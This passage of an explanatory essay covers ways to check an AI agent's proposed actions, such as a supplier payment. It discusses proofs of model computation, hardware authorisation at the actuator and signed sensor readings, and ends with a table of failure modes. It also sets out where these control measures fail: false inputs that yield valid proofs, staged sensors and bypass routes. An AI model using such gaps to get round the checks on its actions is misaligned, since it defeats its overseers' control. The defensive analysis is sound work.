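Such proofs were impractical for AI until a few years ago, and people often still describe them that way. In 2022, Daniel Kang and colleagues proved the output of an image classifier with a few million weights, which was a good result at the time. Two years later, Haochen Sun, Jason Li and Hongyang Zhang introduced zkLLM, which proves a full pass through a language model with 13 billion weights in under 15 minutes and produces a proof smaller than 200 kilobytes. In 2025, zkGPT proved a pass through GPT-2, which has a little over 100 million weights, in under 25 seconds. Newer provers are probably faster.

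These times rule out a proof for every step of an agent that browses the web, but they are acceptable for an invoice due next week. A 15-minute wait lengthens the gap between check and action, but a delivery record that changes on average once in 30 days has only about a 0.03 per cent chance of changing during that wait. Model size is the greater obstacle, because leading models have many times more than 13 billion weights. An agent may also make dozens of calls before it proposes a payment.

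The gate's decision is easier to prove than the model's, because counting signatures and evaluating a policy take a tiny fraction of the arithmetic in a language model. General-purpose provers already handle much heavier conventional programs. In May 2025 the company Succinct reported proving 93 per cent of a large sample of Ethereum blocks in under 12 seconds each, the interval between new blocks, though it needed a large cluster of graphics processors. Where nothing about the program or its data is secret, an auditor can rerun the program instead, which takes less computation than proving it.

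Users of such proofs no longer have to trust whoever ran the program, but they have to trust the proof system and the programmers who implemented it. In January 2025, Dmitry Khovratovich, Ron Rothblum and Lev Soukhanov constructed a program for which a standard kind of proof system accepts a false result. Proofs about AI models usually cover a version of the model with rounded arithmetic, whose answers can differ slightly from the original's.

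Faster proofs would still cover only the computation. A proof guarantees that *y* = *f*(*x*) for the *x* that the gate received, not that *x* is true. If a delivery report is false, the gate can wrongly approve a payment and still produce a valid proof. The proof may also make the error harder to dispute, because people who see it attached to the payment may not think to ask about the input.

### Hardware at the actuator

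All of this happens before the action. Another idea is to build the check into the device that acts. *Computation Is Not Authority* (Das, 2026) describes a "Finality Sink", the point where an operation would take effect, such as a payment system or a motor controller. As with Wu and colleagues' single-use grants, a protected component authorises one particular action, and the sink verifies the authorisation immediately before acting.

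A companion draft, *Stopping AI Hallucinations and Unsafe Acts from Becoming Real-World Consequences* (2026), goes further and proposes a device that cannot act alone. The authorisation supplies something the device lacks, such as part of a key. For example, a payment service with half a signing key could not pay anyone until the gate released the other half. This is stronger than a software check, which an intruder might switch off.

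The two documents are Internet-Drafts, working papers that anyone can submit to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops many of the internet's technical standards. They are individual, informational drafts, not standards, and the IETF has not endorsed them. They expire on 13 March 2027 unless Das renews or replaces them. Das is an independent inventor, and the companion draft lists related patent applications, so anyone who wants to build the design should look into licensing. *Computation Is Not Authority* includes a reference implementation, but its delays were measured locally and don't show how real machinery would perform.

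Such a device would help most against an actuator that runs something other than the approved action. It could not verify whether the goods arrived. The companion draft requires the facts behind an action to be checked against permitted evidence, but some oracle still has to supply that evidence. The hardware also controls only what is wired through it. A valve that rejects unsigned commands may still have a manual handle, so securing the motor is not enough for complete mediation.

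Sakurai proposes keeping the processor in a guarded building to prevent cheap physical attacks. This is harder to do for an actuator, which has to be where the action happens, and that may be a roadside cabinet or someone else's factory.

### Staging a signed reading

The same hardware can sit inside a sensor and sign each reading as it is taken. This removes the clerk and the warehouse software from the path, so nobody can alter the number on the way. But a sensor measures only the conditions at its own location, and people can manipulate those. In a refrigerated lorry, a thermometer packed in ice can report 4 degrees while the cargo warms up. A scale at the loading bay signs the same reading for 800 kilograms of bricks as for 800 kilograms of machine parts. A tracking device proves only its own location, and a thief may have taken the goods and left the device on the pallet.

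Cameras that sign their photographs have the same weakness, since a camera pointed at a good screen will sign a photograph of a fake scene. Faults in the camera can also produce misleading signatures. In September 2025, Nikon suspended the service that supports signed photographs on its Z6III camera and revoked the certificates, after a user got the camera to sign an image it had not taken.

More sensors make staging harder. A supplier who has to fool a scale, a camera and a tag reader at once needs more preparation than one who bribes a clerk, and that may be enough to deter fraud over 40,000 euros. The company benefits most if it chooses and places the sensors itself. Even then, the sensors won't reveal that the machine parts are defective, so somebody has to open the box to find out.

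### The invoice again

The table applies the three technologies to the four ways in which the payment can go wrong while the gate works perfectly:

| Failure | Trusted execution environment | Proof of web data | Proof of computation |
|---|---|---|---|
| The warehouse reports a delivery that never happened. | No help. The attested gate processes the false report correctly. | Catches a forged copy of the carrier's page, but not a false entry on the real one. | No help. It proves that the decision follows from the false report. |
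| The goods go back after the check. | Helps only if the attested program asks again before paying. | A fresh proof just before payment shows the return, if the website has recorded it. | No help. The proof stays valid for the old report. |
| The payment service makes a different payment. | Prevents a secret change to the service's program, if the bank credential exists only inside the environment. A bug in the agreed program remains. | Can reveal the wrong payment afterwards, from the bank's website. | Shows that the service calculated the right instruction, but not that it sent that one. |
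| Someone pays by another route, or the bank never completes the transfer. | No help with other bank logins or with the bank itself. | Can reveal either problem afterwards, if the bank's website is accurate. | No help. |
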